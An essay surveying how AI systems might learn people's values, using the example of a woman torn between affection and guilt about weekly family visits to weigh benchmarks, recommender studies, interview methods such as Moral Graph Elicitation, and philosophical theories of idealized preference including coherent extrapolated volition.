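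In *A Model of Justification* (2020), a person chooses what she most wants from the options she can justify, and she can use different justifications on different occasions. Leila might decide that a slight cough is a good reason to stay at home, but only on Sundays when her friend is free. With enough such choices, the model can often recover her true preference, which she may also reveal directly when she chooses anonymously. But it may be wrong to call this preference "true" if Leila endorses the duty, because what she would do with nobody watching may then be a lapse.

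Correctly inferring a constraint does not show whether the person endorses it. An algorithm could infer a strict rule for each of two people, the nurse and the man who always clears his plate, but only the nurse agrees with her rule.

### Do language models find the underlying value?

Language models learn from a great deal of text about parents, promises and guilt, so they might supply some of the assumptions that a calendar lacks. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on a related problem. Each model saw a series of choices in which a user always preferred, for example, an AI agent that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was just and informal. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked whether the user would prefer an informal agent that avoided harm or a formal one that was just.

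On average, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The score was about the same with a handful of examples as with 40. This is unsurprising, since further choices of the same kind don't show whether the value or the style was responsible. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

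The examples supported both answers equally, so the models made no logical mistake. Their scores show which answer they tend to give when the data support both. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, are also well behind current ones.

A better score would not necessarily help Leila either. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe deep values as second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense, but their list includes conformity, tradition and fidelity, which people often follow under pressure. The models scored highest on tradition, at 51%, and fidelity was among their lowest scores. A model that scored 100% could infer that Leila's choices follow family tradition without inferring whether she wishes they didn't.

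*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested newer models, including the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on preferences that users had not expressed but that followed from the same reasons as preferences they had expressed. The models did worse on the unexpressed preferences. With a reminder, several models did better on the unexpressed preferences than they had on the expressed ones without a reminder, but the GPT-5 models did not.

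Stated reasons can provide information that more choices do not. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for robot tasks. Models trained on comparisons alone improved only slightly when the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, because the additional data reinforced their reliance on misleading features. A method that also used a reason for each preference kept improving with more data. However, people have little cause to feel guilty about why they prefer one robot's movements to another's. If the assistant asked why Leila went last Sunday, the fond Leila and the guilty Leila could give the same answer, that they wanted to see their parents.

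## What people say when asked

If asking Leila why she went doesn't reveal whether she went out of fondness or guilt, the assistant could ask whether she would ideally spend her Sundays that way. But "ideally" could mean what she hopes for or what she thinks a good daughter would do, and in version B these may be very different.

### Ideal selves and ought selves

The psychologist Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, treated hopes and duties as separate standards against which a person measures her actual self, the person she takes herself to be. Her ideal self has the qualities she hopes to have, and her ought self has the qualities she thinks it is her duty to have. *Disinhibition of negative true self for identity reconstructions in cyberspace* gives the example of a shy, lazy programmer whose ideal self is an outgoing pop singer. His ought self is a husband who works harder for the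 family, as he and his wife both believe he should.

Each standard can come from the person herself or from someone important to her, such as a parent, so Leila can fall short of four standards.

| | Her own standard | Her parents' standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | She hopes to be someone who enjoys her parents' company. | They hope she will hold the family together. |
| **Ought** | She thinks she should come when one of them is ill. | They think she should come every Sunday. |

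In version B, the rule about Sundays belongs at the bottom right. Leila can feel it even when her parents aren't around. In *Own Versus Other Standpoints in Self-Regulation*, Moretti and Higgins call a person's internal representation of other people's values and standards for her an "inner audience", and contrast it with her own standpoint. Leila means something similar when she says her family drilled the rule into her.

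If each kind of shortfall had its own emotion, the assistant could tell from Leila's feelings which standard she was falling short of. According to *Positive Identity as a Positive Youth Development Construct*, Higgins's theory links falling short of one's own ideals with disappointment, of one's own oughts with feelings of moral worthlessness, and of other people's oughts with fear. Dreading the next phone call would then mean that Leila was falling short of her mother's standard, and feeling like a bad person would mean that she was falling short of her own.

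The evidence for such neat links is mixed. *Do we interpret ambiguity and feel according to how we define ourselves?* tested the prediction that gaps between the actual and ideal selves are associated with depressive symptoms, and gaps between the actual and ought selves with anxiety. Both gaps were associated with both kinds of symptoms, though some earlier studies had supported the prediction. The theory could also mislead the assistant in Leila's case. In version B she feels like a bad daughter, which under the theory would suggest she has failed a standard of her own, but she thinks the standard is wrong.

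### "Want" and "should"

Max Bazerman, Katherine Milkman and colleagues study conflicts between what people want to do and what they think they should do. In this research, a "want" option is tempting now and a "should" option is better in the long run. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Todd Rogers and Bazerman examined four months of records from an online DVD rental service. Customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, longer than "want" films, such as action movies, presumably because they put off watching them.

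"Should" can express prudence as well as duty. A customer who says he should watch a documentary may think it would do him good, but he doesn't owe it to anyone to watch it. Leila's "I should go on Sunday" is about what she owes her parents. In version B, she might also say on a calm Tuesday, "I should stop going every week." She would then have one "want", to stay at home, and two contradictory "shoulds". An assistant that sided with "should" against "want" would still have to choose between the two "shoulds".

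The question "What would you ideally want?" has the same problem. In version B, Leila might reply, "Ideally I'd go every week and be happy to", because she still measures herself against the daughter her parents hope for. Or she might reply, "Ideally I'd go when I felt like it." She might also say that ideally her parents would live round the corner, but they live two hours away, so that answer doesn't help plan her Sunday. An assistant that heard only the first reply would record the duty as her ideal.

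### A recommender for ideal preferences

The question is vague but can be useful. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender to predict what people actually wanted to read and another to predict what they ideally wanted to read.

Researchers first showed 52 social media posts about news articles to 898 people. For each article, people rated on 100-point scales "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles, using only the read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42. The article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three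 at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave read-now and save-for-later answers about the 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation for one of the other ten articles, chosen to fit their predicted actual preferences, to fit their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. They could accept it or choose a random article instead, but everyone was given the recommended one to read so that the researchers could compare reactions fairly. Both personalized recommenders beat the random one on every measure. To compare the two with each other, Khambatta and colleagues looked at the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different articles.

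| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose to read the article** | 52% | 40% |
| **Enjoyed it (1 to 7)** | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| **Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7)** | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| **Felt better off after reading (1 to 7)** | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| **Thought the company had their best interest at heart (1 to 7)** | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| **Would use the service again (1 to 7)** | 3.30 | 3.48 |
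| **Would pay per month** | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The recommender for ideal preferences got almost a quarter fewer clicks than the one for actual preferences, but people thought it served them better. It was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, while the other was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Ten of the eleven predictions the researchers registered before the experiment were correct. The exception was that people given articles for their actual preferences were no more likely to say they would read similar ones in future.

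Khambatta and colleagues describe ideal preferences as what each person is striving for. But their question didn't define "ideally", so someone might give the finance tips a high rating because she cares about her family's security, or because she is ashamed of knowing nothing about pensions. Participants in the main experiment never answered the question, since the models inferred their ideals. None of the eleven outcome questions covered whether people would have felt guilty about skipping the article, or whether they were glad to have the ideal that made it appealing.

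The results also don't show indirectly whether people endorsed their ideals or only felt obliged to follow them. A person who reads out of guilt may also enjoy the article less and still feel that her time was well spent, because she did what she thought she ought to. The extra 35 cents a month is slight evidence that people endorsed their ideals, since few people pay to be pressured, though people do pay for gyms they visit mainly out of guilt.

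This may not matter much for news articles, because few people's lives are dominated by guilt about not reading them. It would matter for Leila, because a planner trained on the same question could learn to recommend the visit in version B, and she might even report on Sunday evening that the day had been well spent. To find out whether an ideal is a pressure, the researchers could also have asked whether people would feel bad about not reading each article and, if so, whether they would like that feeling to go away.

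### Judging someone else's real wishes

A developer might ask human annotators or a language model to judge from Leila's messages what she really wants, instead of relying on her answer. Experiments on the "true self", the person someone supposedly is deep down, suggest that the judges' own morals would partly shape their judgments.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave each of 54 students one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one story, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to act in ways that foster discrimination, and he wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels drawn toward equality, and he wishes he didn't. Jim rejects the feeling in both stories, so it isn't one of his values on Frankfurt's or Watson's account.

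The students rated how much they agreed that Jim nonetheless valued what he felt drawn to, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination. They thought Jim's feelings and his beliefs each drew him about equally in both stories. But they were more inclined to say that his true self drew him toward equality than toward discrimination, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the difference in their judgements about his values.

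An earlier experiment by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe is closer to Leila's situation in version B, because it asked directly whether a person's considered belief belonged to his true self. In one case, a man feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is acceptable. In another, a man wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that doing so is wrong. Liberal participants tended to assign the first man's belief to his true self but not the second man's, and conservative participants tended to do the opposite, so neither group consistently sided with reflection or with feeling.

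Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two related experiments from the same paper, but not this one, with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, such as an atheist who became religious or a sexist who came to treat women as equals, and rated from 1 to 9 how far the change came from the person's true self. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction. Conservatives gave 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. The gap was considerably larger than in the original experiment.

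An annotator who thinks daughters should visit their parents might therefore conclude from Leila's messages in version B that deep down she loves going, while one who values independence might conclude that she wants to be free. Even if a hundred annotators agreed, that might only reflect a shared view about daughters. A language model trained on their labels would probably learn the same habit, although these experiments tested only people.

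The annotators wouldn't necessarily be mistaken. Knobe and a colleague based the second Jim loosely on Huckleberry Finn, and many readers think Huck does value his friend's freedom, whatever he believes about slavery. Perhaps the ordinary meaning of "value" refers partly to what is good. But if so, a developer who asks annotators what Leila values will get a mixture of facts about her and their opinions about families, with no way to separate them.

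Leila may judge herself in the same way. On average, Lee and Feldman's participants rated the moral goodness of their own true selves at 83 out of 100, and that of the average person's true self at 72. If people expect to be good deep down, asking Leila what she *really* wants may prompt her to name whichever wish seems more virtuous. As long as guilt makes visiting seem virtuous, she is likely to name the visit.

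### Answers that change

People also give different answers to the same question at different times. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 AI conference paper, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

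On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison between about 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. At the upper end, and if each answer is independent of the others, the probability that two answers from the same person will disagree is

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

If Leila says on Friday that she should visit and on Tuesday that she shouldn't, it might be because she finds the question hard, not because she has changed her mind.

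Keswani and colleagues found signs of more than one kind of change. Some participants gradually took fewer features into account, which might reflect a clearer view of what mattered or only a wish to finish. Others' choices seemed to vary at random. The researchers think AI systems should follow real changes in moral judgement and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention, but they think choices alone can't distinguish the two. They also ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, her later one, an average or something else.

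Averaging tends to cancel out random errors, but it would not remove the effect of guilt. Suppose Leila rates the visit 9 out of 10 on the evenings after a missed Sunday and 3 when she is calm. If the assistant asks equally often in both moods, the average will be 6, a rating she never gives. If it asks mostly right after a missed visit, as an assistant reviewing her week might, more answers will only make it more confident that she rates visits highly.

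### An interview about attention

The methods above mostly collect ratings or choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses interviews instead, so people can explain themselves. Its method, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects values from many people and works out which of those values the group considers wiser. The result is meant as a target for training AI models.

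Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and don't treat as merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses something she cherishes. To apply this definition, the researchers record what a person pays attention to when she chooses, and keep an item only if she considers paying attention to it part of living well. A value is a set of such items that she often uses together.

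This format separates values that share a name. One person who values honesty attends to doubts about the evidence for what she is saying, while another attends to bodily sensations to judge whether she fully means it. Klingefjord and colleagues would record two values, but a survey about "honesty" would record only one.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. They come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. She says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.
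2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what she attends to in similar choices. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to enable. It can also ask about a time she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it.
3. The chatbot checks that the items matter to her in themselves and aren't merely instrumental. It then writes them up as a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which she can correct. If someone else has already produced an equivalent card, she sees that one and says how well it represents her.
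4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. The participant reads three of them and says whether the person became wiser.

One value counts as wiser than another in some context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns. In one story, a person who used to rely on discipline gets absorbed in astronomy and realizes that curiosity is a more enjoyable way to achieve things. If most participants agree that this person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from discipline to curiosity. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

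The researchers use PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, to find the top values. A value ranks highly if people judged it wiser than other highly ranked values, so its position doesn't depend only on direct votes. On the abortion question, the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

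Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% got as far as a values card. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows connecting them. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. People whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

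These figures are impressive for a group discussing abortion, but they mostly measure satisfaction. A person can recognize a duty as hers, and be pleased that somebody wrote it down accurately, without endorsing it. The researchers also acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and that the results might differ in countries such as Nigeria or China.

### Would Leila's duty get through?

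If the assistant interviews Leila in version B about her own weekends in the same format, what it records will depend on which of her answers it follows up.

| What Leila says | What the screening would probably do | What the assistant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Family comes first." | Treat it as a slogan and ask what is behind it | Nothing yet |
| "How awful I'd feel on Sunday night." | Drop it, because avoiding guilt is only a means to feeling better | Nothing about her values, though it has heard about the guilt |
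| "Whether Dad has had any company this week." | Keep it | She cares about his loneliness, which a visit on another day might also relieve |
| "What a good daughter would do." | Keep it if she says it is part of living well | She either agrees with the rule or is still in its grip |

The third answer shows the method at its best, because it distinguishes Leila's concern for her father from the rule that she must come every Sunday, a difference her calendar doesn't record.

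The fourth answer is the hardest to interpret. The format's question is right in principle, since Watson also defined a person's values by what she thinks belongs to a good life. If Leila calmly thinks that measuring herself against her family's idea of a good daughter isn't part of living well, the item should be removed. But the chatbot has to rely on her report, and her guilt may influence what she says. In version A she would give the same answer and mean it, and the card could be identical.

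Two of the interview's follow-up questions make the assistant more likely to record a felt obligation as an endorsed value. One asks what good a rule is there to enable, which assumes that the rule enables some good. The man who can't leave food on his plate could answer "respect for the cook", which he does value, and his card would then seem to justify a rule he finds silly. The other asks about someone the person admires, which could lead Leila to her mother, who never missed a Sunday with her own parents. The card would then describe what Leila's mother paid attention to, and the assistant would have interviewed what Moretti and Higgins call the inner audience.

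Klingefjord and colleagues publish a transcript in which a strict rule still remains after the chatbot's questions. The participant's first message says that abortion would be murder. The chatbot asks about her own decisions, and she describes a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She says she has since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The final card, "Religious Adherence", lists things to attend to, including feelings of loyalty and blessing and "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs". She accepts it, but only for conversations with fellow Christians.

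This participant probably does endorse her rule, since she describes having reconsidered it, so the method may have described her correctly. But the chatbot never asked whether she had wished her faith had less of a hold on her, so it could not have distinguished her from someone who obeys out of fear. Its last questions before the card also strongly encouraged her to say yes. If we replace religion with family, the same card would fit Leila in version B, because it would list the loyalty she feels when she visits and the consequences when she doesn't.

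The comparisons of wisdom might not correct the error. GPT-4 could write a story about a woman who used to visit her family out of duty and learned that time freely given meant more to everyone. Most participants would probably call her wiser. It could also write one about a woman who resented her Sunday visits until her father fell ill and she understood their purpose, and many would call her wiser too. Their votes would reflect what a group of Americans think about families, so other people's moral views would help determine what counts as an improvement for Leila, as in the true-self experiments.

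### Giving values a structure

Edelman and colleagues, who include all three designers of Moral Graph Elicitation, present the method as an early example of a thick model of value. They argue for such models partly because preference data can't distinguish ambition from social pressure. They consider plain text, by contrast, too permissive, because it lets anything count as a value, including political slogans and chatbot suggestions that the user merely went along with. A thick model restricts what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, but doesn't prescribe which values to hold.

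Edelman and colleagues describe several restrictions on what a model could accept as a value or norm. It might accept only criteria that are part of living well, as Klingefjord and colleagues do, or only norms that a community really practises. It might require that a value prove beneficial from many points of view, or that it improve on one the person held before. Edelman and colleagues hope such restrictions will help distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

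Restrictions on form should work well against slogans and addictions, but they are less suited to family duties, because a duty that someone resents can have the same form as one she embraces. Edelman and colleagues list love, responsibility and keeping promises among the things most people would recognize as legitimate values or norms, and Leila's rule is about love and responsibility. A community practises it, and it probably benefits many families. It could pass all of these tests except the last, and it would fail that one only if Leila had come to see something better.

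They also object that cleaning up preference data requires ideas from outside the data, such as what counts as full information. The interview also depends on an outside idea, that of living well, which Leila has to apply herself. Edelman and colleagues would reply that it is better to bring in such ideas openly. They have a point, since the assistant can at least ask her what she means.

### Reflecting on particular cases

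*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* has people judge examples first and explain their judgments afterwards. The user names a value, such as respect, and comments on varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then suggests which features the user may be relying on and others she might have overlooked. She says which of them matter and why, and can revise her view.

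The system then looks for the example it is least sure about. If it gives a probability p that the user would approve, its uncertainty is

1 − |p − (1 − p)|

A probability of 0.55 gives an uncertainty of 0.9, and 0.95 gives 0.1. The system asks her about the most uncertain example and adds her explanation to the conversation. In the full design it repeats this until its uncertainty is low, though each participant in the experiments did it only once. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

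The researchers tested this on 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether an agent picking apples in a simple game behaved respectfully, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid harming someone. The system predicted their judgements 9 to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. That is encouraging for such a short conversation, but the people were university participants, and those judging the apple game had no personal stake in it.

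Accuracy here means how often the system's predictions matched the labels that the same person gave to 50 further cases right after the dialogue. If Leila felt guilty throughout, the system could predict all her labels correctly and still enforce the rule she rejects.

For someone like her, the search for telling examples is the more promising part. Her early comments might leave the assistant unsure how she would rate a weekend with a long lunch at her parents' house on Saturday and nothing on Sunday. If she likes that plan, their company probably matters more to her than the day. If she marks it down although her parents would be just as happy, the assistant has found a rule about Sundays that goes beyond wanting to see them. It would still have to ask her whether she wants to keep that rule.

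## What a person would want after ideal reflection

Whether Leila wants to keep the rule may depend on what she knows and what she has been thinking about when the assistant asks. Many philosophers therefore rely on a person's idealized preference instead of her present answer. Her idealized preference is what she would want under better conditions, such as with fuller information and after careful thought. We could then test whether a duty backed by guilt is really hers by asking whether she would still endorse it after ideal reflection.

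### Facts on repeat

The American philosopher Richard Brandt described an unusually concrete form of this test in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which doesn't require a therapist, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, lists the influences that Brandt ruled out, including other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. This would exclude Leila's mother telling her what good daughters do. Brandt defined a desire or aversion as rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

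Brandt expected facts to have this power because he thought that people acquire many desires by association and can undo the associations. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper considers discrimination, which means reminding oneself how a thing differs from others that resemble it, the most important method for Brandt's argument. As a girl, Leila may have learned to dread her mother's silence after a missed Sunday. If her mother now shrugs off missed visits, Leila could remind herself whenever the guilt starts that her mother no longer reacts as she did thirty years ago.

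Piper also goes through four kinds of desire that Brandt thought mistaken. Leila's guilt could have any of these origins.

| Origin of the desire | Piper's example | What it might be for Leila |
|---|---|---|
| **False belief** | Wanting to be a stockbroker to please parents who would rather their child were happy | She thinks her parents sit alone on Sundays, but they play cards with the neighbours. |
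| **Culture, without experience** | Disliking a low-prestige job that might be satisfying | She has heard all her life about neglectful daughters and has never met one. |
| **Untypical example** | Fearing all dogs after one bite | Her father had a fall on a Sunday when she stayed at home. |
| **Early deprivation** | Craving wealth after a poor childhood | As a child she got little attention except on family Sundays. |

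The card games would probably make a difference. Piper doubts that reflecting on a deprived childhood would change much, because a rich person who remembers being poor may feel proud and want the money even more. Leila might likewise remember how hard she worked for her parents' attention and become more attached to the Sundays that earned it.

Brandt accepted that his definition counts as rational any desire or aversion learned so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish it. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends would then have a rational desire to drink. Similarly, the more thoroughly Leila's family drilled the rule into her, the more likely her guilt would be to count as rational. Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. Facts would weaken an irrational desire, create or strengthen a rational one, and have no effect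 on a non-rational one. Guilt that no fact could change would then be non-rational, which seems a fairer description than Brandt's.

Even with this repair, the test measures how Leila's guilt responds to facts, whereas endorsement depends on what she thinks of the guilt. In version B, the guilt might survive any number of facts even though she still rejected it. In version A, repeatedly thinking about missed Sundays might dull the guilt, even though she still believed she ought to visit and was sorry to feel it less. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects that Brandt's method separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Sennett adds that drugs and conditioning can also change desires, so Brandt needed a further reason to think that facts reveal the nature of a desire and drugs don't.

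### Advice from a better-informed self

Ideal-adviser theories define a person's good by what a better-informed version of her would advise. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. One of his examples is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

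Michael Smith developed a similar theory in the 1990s about what people have reason to do. In an example he adapted from Watson, a man has just lost a humiliating game of squash and wants to hit his opponent with his racquet. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the actual man would lose control if he got that close, so the fully rational version would advise him to leave. Smith also expected fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in a given situation. If he was right, Leila's ideal adviser and her brother's would agree about what a grown child in Leila's position should do.

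The case of Leila, the squash player, shows why such advice is hard to interpret. Her adviser might feel no guilt and think the Sunday rule baseless, but still tell the actual Leila to go this week because she would otherwise spend the day at home feeling wretched. An assistant that knew only the advice would wrongly conclude that the adviser still accepted the duty. It would also need to know whether the adviser wanted Leila to keep feeling bound by the rule.

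Theories of this kind may also leave duties out from the start. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces many of them to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer if she knew both well and set moral considerations aside. Theorists of well-being have a reason to exclude moral considerations, since otherwise nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good for someone else's. But if Leila's adviser has to ignore what daughters owe their parents, the adviser's preference for a Sunday at home is no evidence of whether Leila would endorse the duty.

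### What the adviser would have to know

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that the choice of representation can change what a person wants. Leila's drive takes about two hundred hours a year. If her parents live another ten years, she has about five hundred Sundays left with them. Both statements are accurate, but the first makes her want to stay home and the second makes her want to make the drive. Requiring that she be "vividly informed" doesn't determine which statement to use.

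Brandt could reply that she should consider both. But according to Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he conceded that people can't hold everything in mind adequately, or even equally, at once. An ideal mind might manage it, but it's unclear how much such a mind could tell us about Leila.

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty. To compare lives properly, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences rule out others. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Similarly, Leila has felt that she must visit her parents, so she can't find out what visiting them would be like if she had never felt that. An adviser who had lived all of Leila's possible lives might also have a very different character from hers, and Rosati questioned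 why such an adviser's preferences should have authority over the actual person.

One reply is that the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But she would then remember them as one person, with one temperament, so her authority would again be in doubt. A more modest reply works better for Leila, because she is choosing between kinds of Sunday, not between whole lives. A few free Sundays would teach her much of what she needs to know. Sobel helped make the case against informed-desire theories but still considers them the most plausible accounts of well-being.

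### Why idealize?

In a 2005 paper, "Why Idealize?", the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies replacing actual desires with improved ones in these theories. His target is subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of her desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because any reading would be correct. Similarly, Enoch argued, it makes sense to improve Leila's desires only if they are supposed to track something that is good independently of them, which subjectivists deny. He concluded that subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, which give implausible results, and no good reason to switch to ideal ones. He made an exception for theories openly meant to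 revise how we think about value.

Sobel answers that information gives a person an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would have her clear her palate between flavours, be equally hungry for each and taste them in varying orders. Nobody needs to know in advance which flavour should win, because the precautions are there to make sure she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is.

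This is a good answer to Enoch, but it covers only part of Leila's problem. She pictures her mother sitting at a table laid for three on a Sunday she misses, and a better forecast could correct that picture. But her guilt is more than a prediction about how the day will go, so the forecast would not settle whether she owes her parents a weekly visit.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point about eight cases in which someone seems to be wrong about what she values. Only one is a plain mistake of fact. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause but would give it up if she realized she had only wanted to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. To correct them, an ideal procedure has to reject Betty's desire because of its origin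 and Harriet's because another of her desires opposes it. Leila in version B resembles both of them. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory.

An assistant could avoid appealing to an ideal self and follow the present desires that Leila identifies with. Robert Noggle has defended a theory of a person's good along these lines. Enoch replied that this theory faces an exactly analogous challenge, because Noggle must also explain why some desires count and others don't.

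### Coherent extrapolated volition

AI researchers took up idealized preferences because they doubted that a very powerful system should act on people's current wishes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a system should start from what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had done more of their growing up together. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

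The clause about the people we wished we were deals with second-order desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A system that could inspect his mind finds that he hates Steve and that his other reasons are rationalizations. It works out that Fred would be horrified by his plan if he had less hatred, and concludes that the killing is not part of his volition.

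We can try the same thing with Leila. If she wishes she were less ruled by guilt, the system would model her with less of it and see whether she still wanted to visit every week. This would be a better guide to what she wants than her calendar, since in version B the weekly rule might well disappear while her concern for her father remained. But she might also wish she were a more devoted daughter, and the system would then have to extrapolate her in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that uncertainty about what kind of person to be can make hundreds or millions of other decisions harder to predict.

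He added that the system should extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". It would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included before asking what Fred's volition is. Leila could therefore exclude her guilt at the start, though one of her present wishes would then determine which of the others count. The phrase about growing up together also matters for her, because Yudkowsky did not want to model people as if they made decisions alone in a padded cell. If her parents reflected too, they might release her from the rule or explain it in a way she could accept.

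Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes what one person would want with more information, more time to consider moral arguments, and better self-knowledge. To illustrate self-knowledge, it gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. A printout of Leila's emotions might show that what she calls guilt is mostly fear of a scene, or mostly love, but she would still have to decide what to conclude from it.

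### Adding up the fragments

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, set out a different approach in 2019. It starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons that people make in their heads, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor" with everything else held fixed. A learner would elicit them with short hypothetical questions that leave the person in roughly her usual state of mind, because a long interview could create new preferences. The learner would then weight these preferences, extend them to unfamiliar situations and combine them into a single utility function, which assigns every outcome a number. Meta-preferences, Armstrong's term for preferences about preferences, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

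Suppose that Leila's affection counts 3 in favour of a visit, her guilt counts 4 in favour, and her wish for a free day counts 5 against. The total is

3 + 4 − 5 = 2

so the synthesis favours the visit. If her wish to be less ruled by guilt halves its weight, the total becomes 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, a tie. If it cuts the weight to a quarter, the total is −1 and she stays at home. She may also want to be more generous, and if this raises the weight of her affection from 3 to 4.5, a halved guilt gives 1.5 and she goes after all. All these versions respect her meta-preferences, and they disagree about Sunday.

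Armstrong contrasts the fear of touching fire, which people are happy to keep, with a fear of flying that someone would rather lose. His method treats Leila's guilt in much the same way, giving it a weight that depends partly on what she thinks of it. Her view doesn't automatically override the guilt, so a faint wish to be rid of it would make little difference.

He aimed for an adequate synthesis and accepted that there were many ways to carry it out, hoping that all of them would at least avoid disasters. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If Leila can't rank what she owes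 her parents against what she owes her friends, the sum will produce a ranking she doesn't have.

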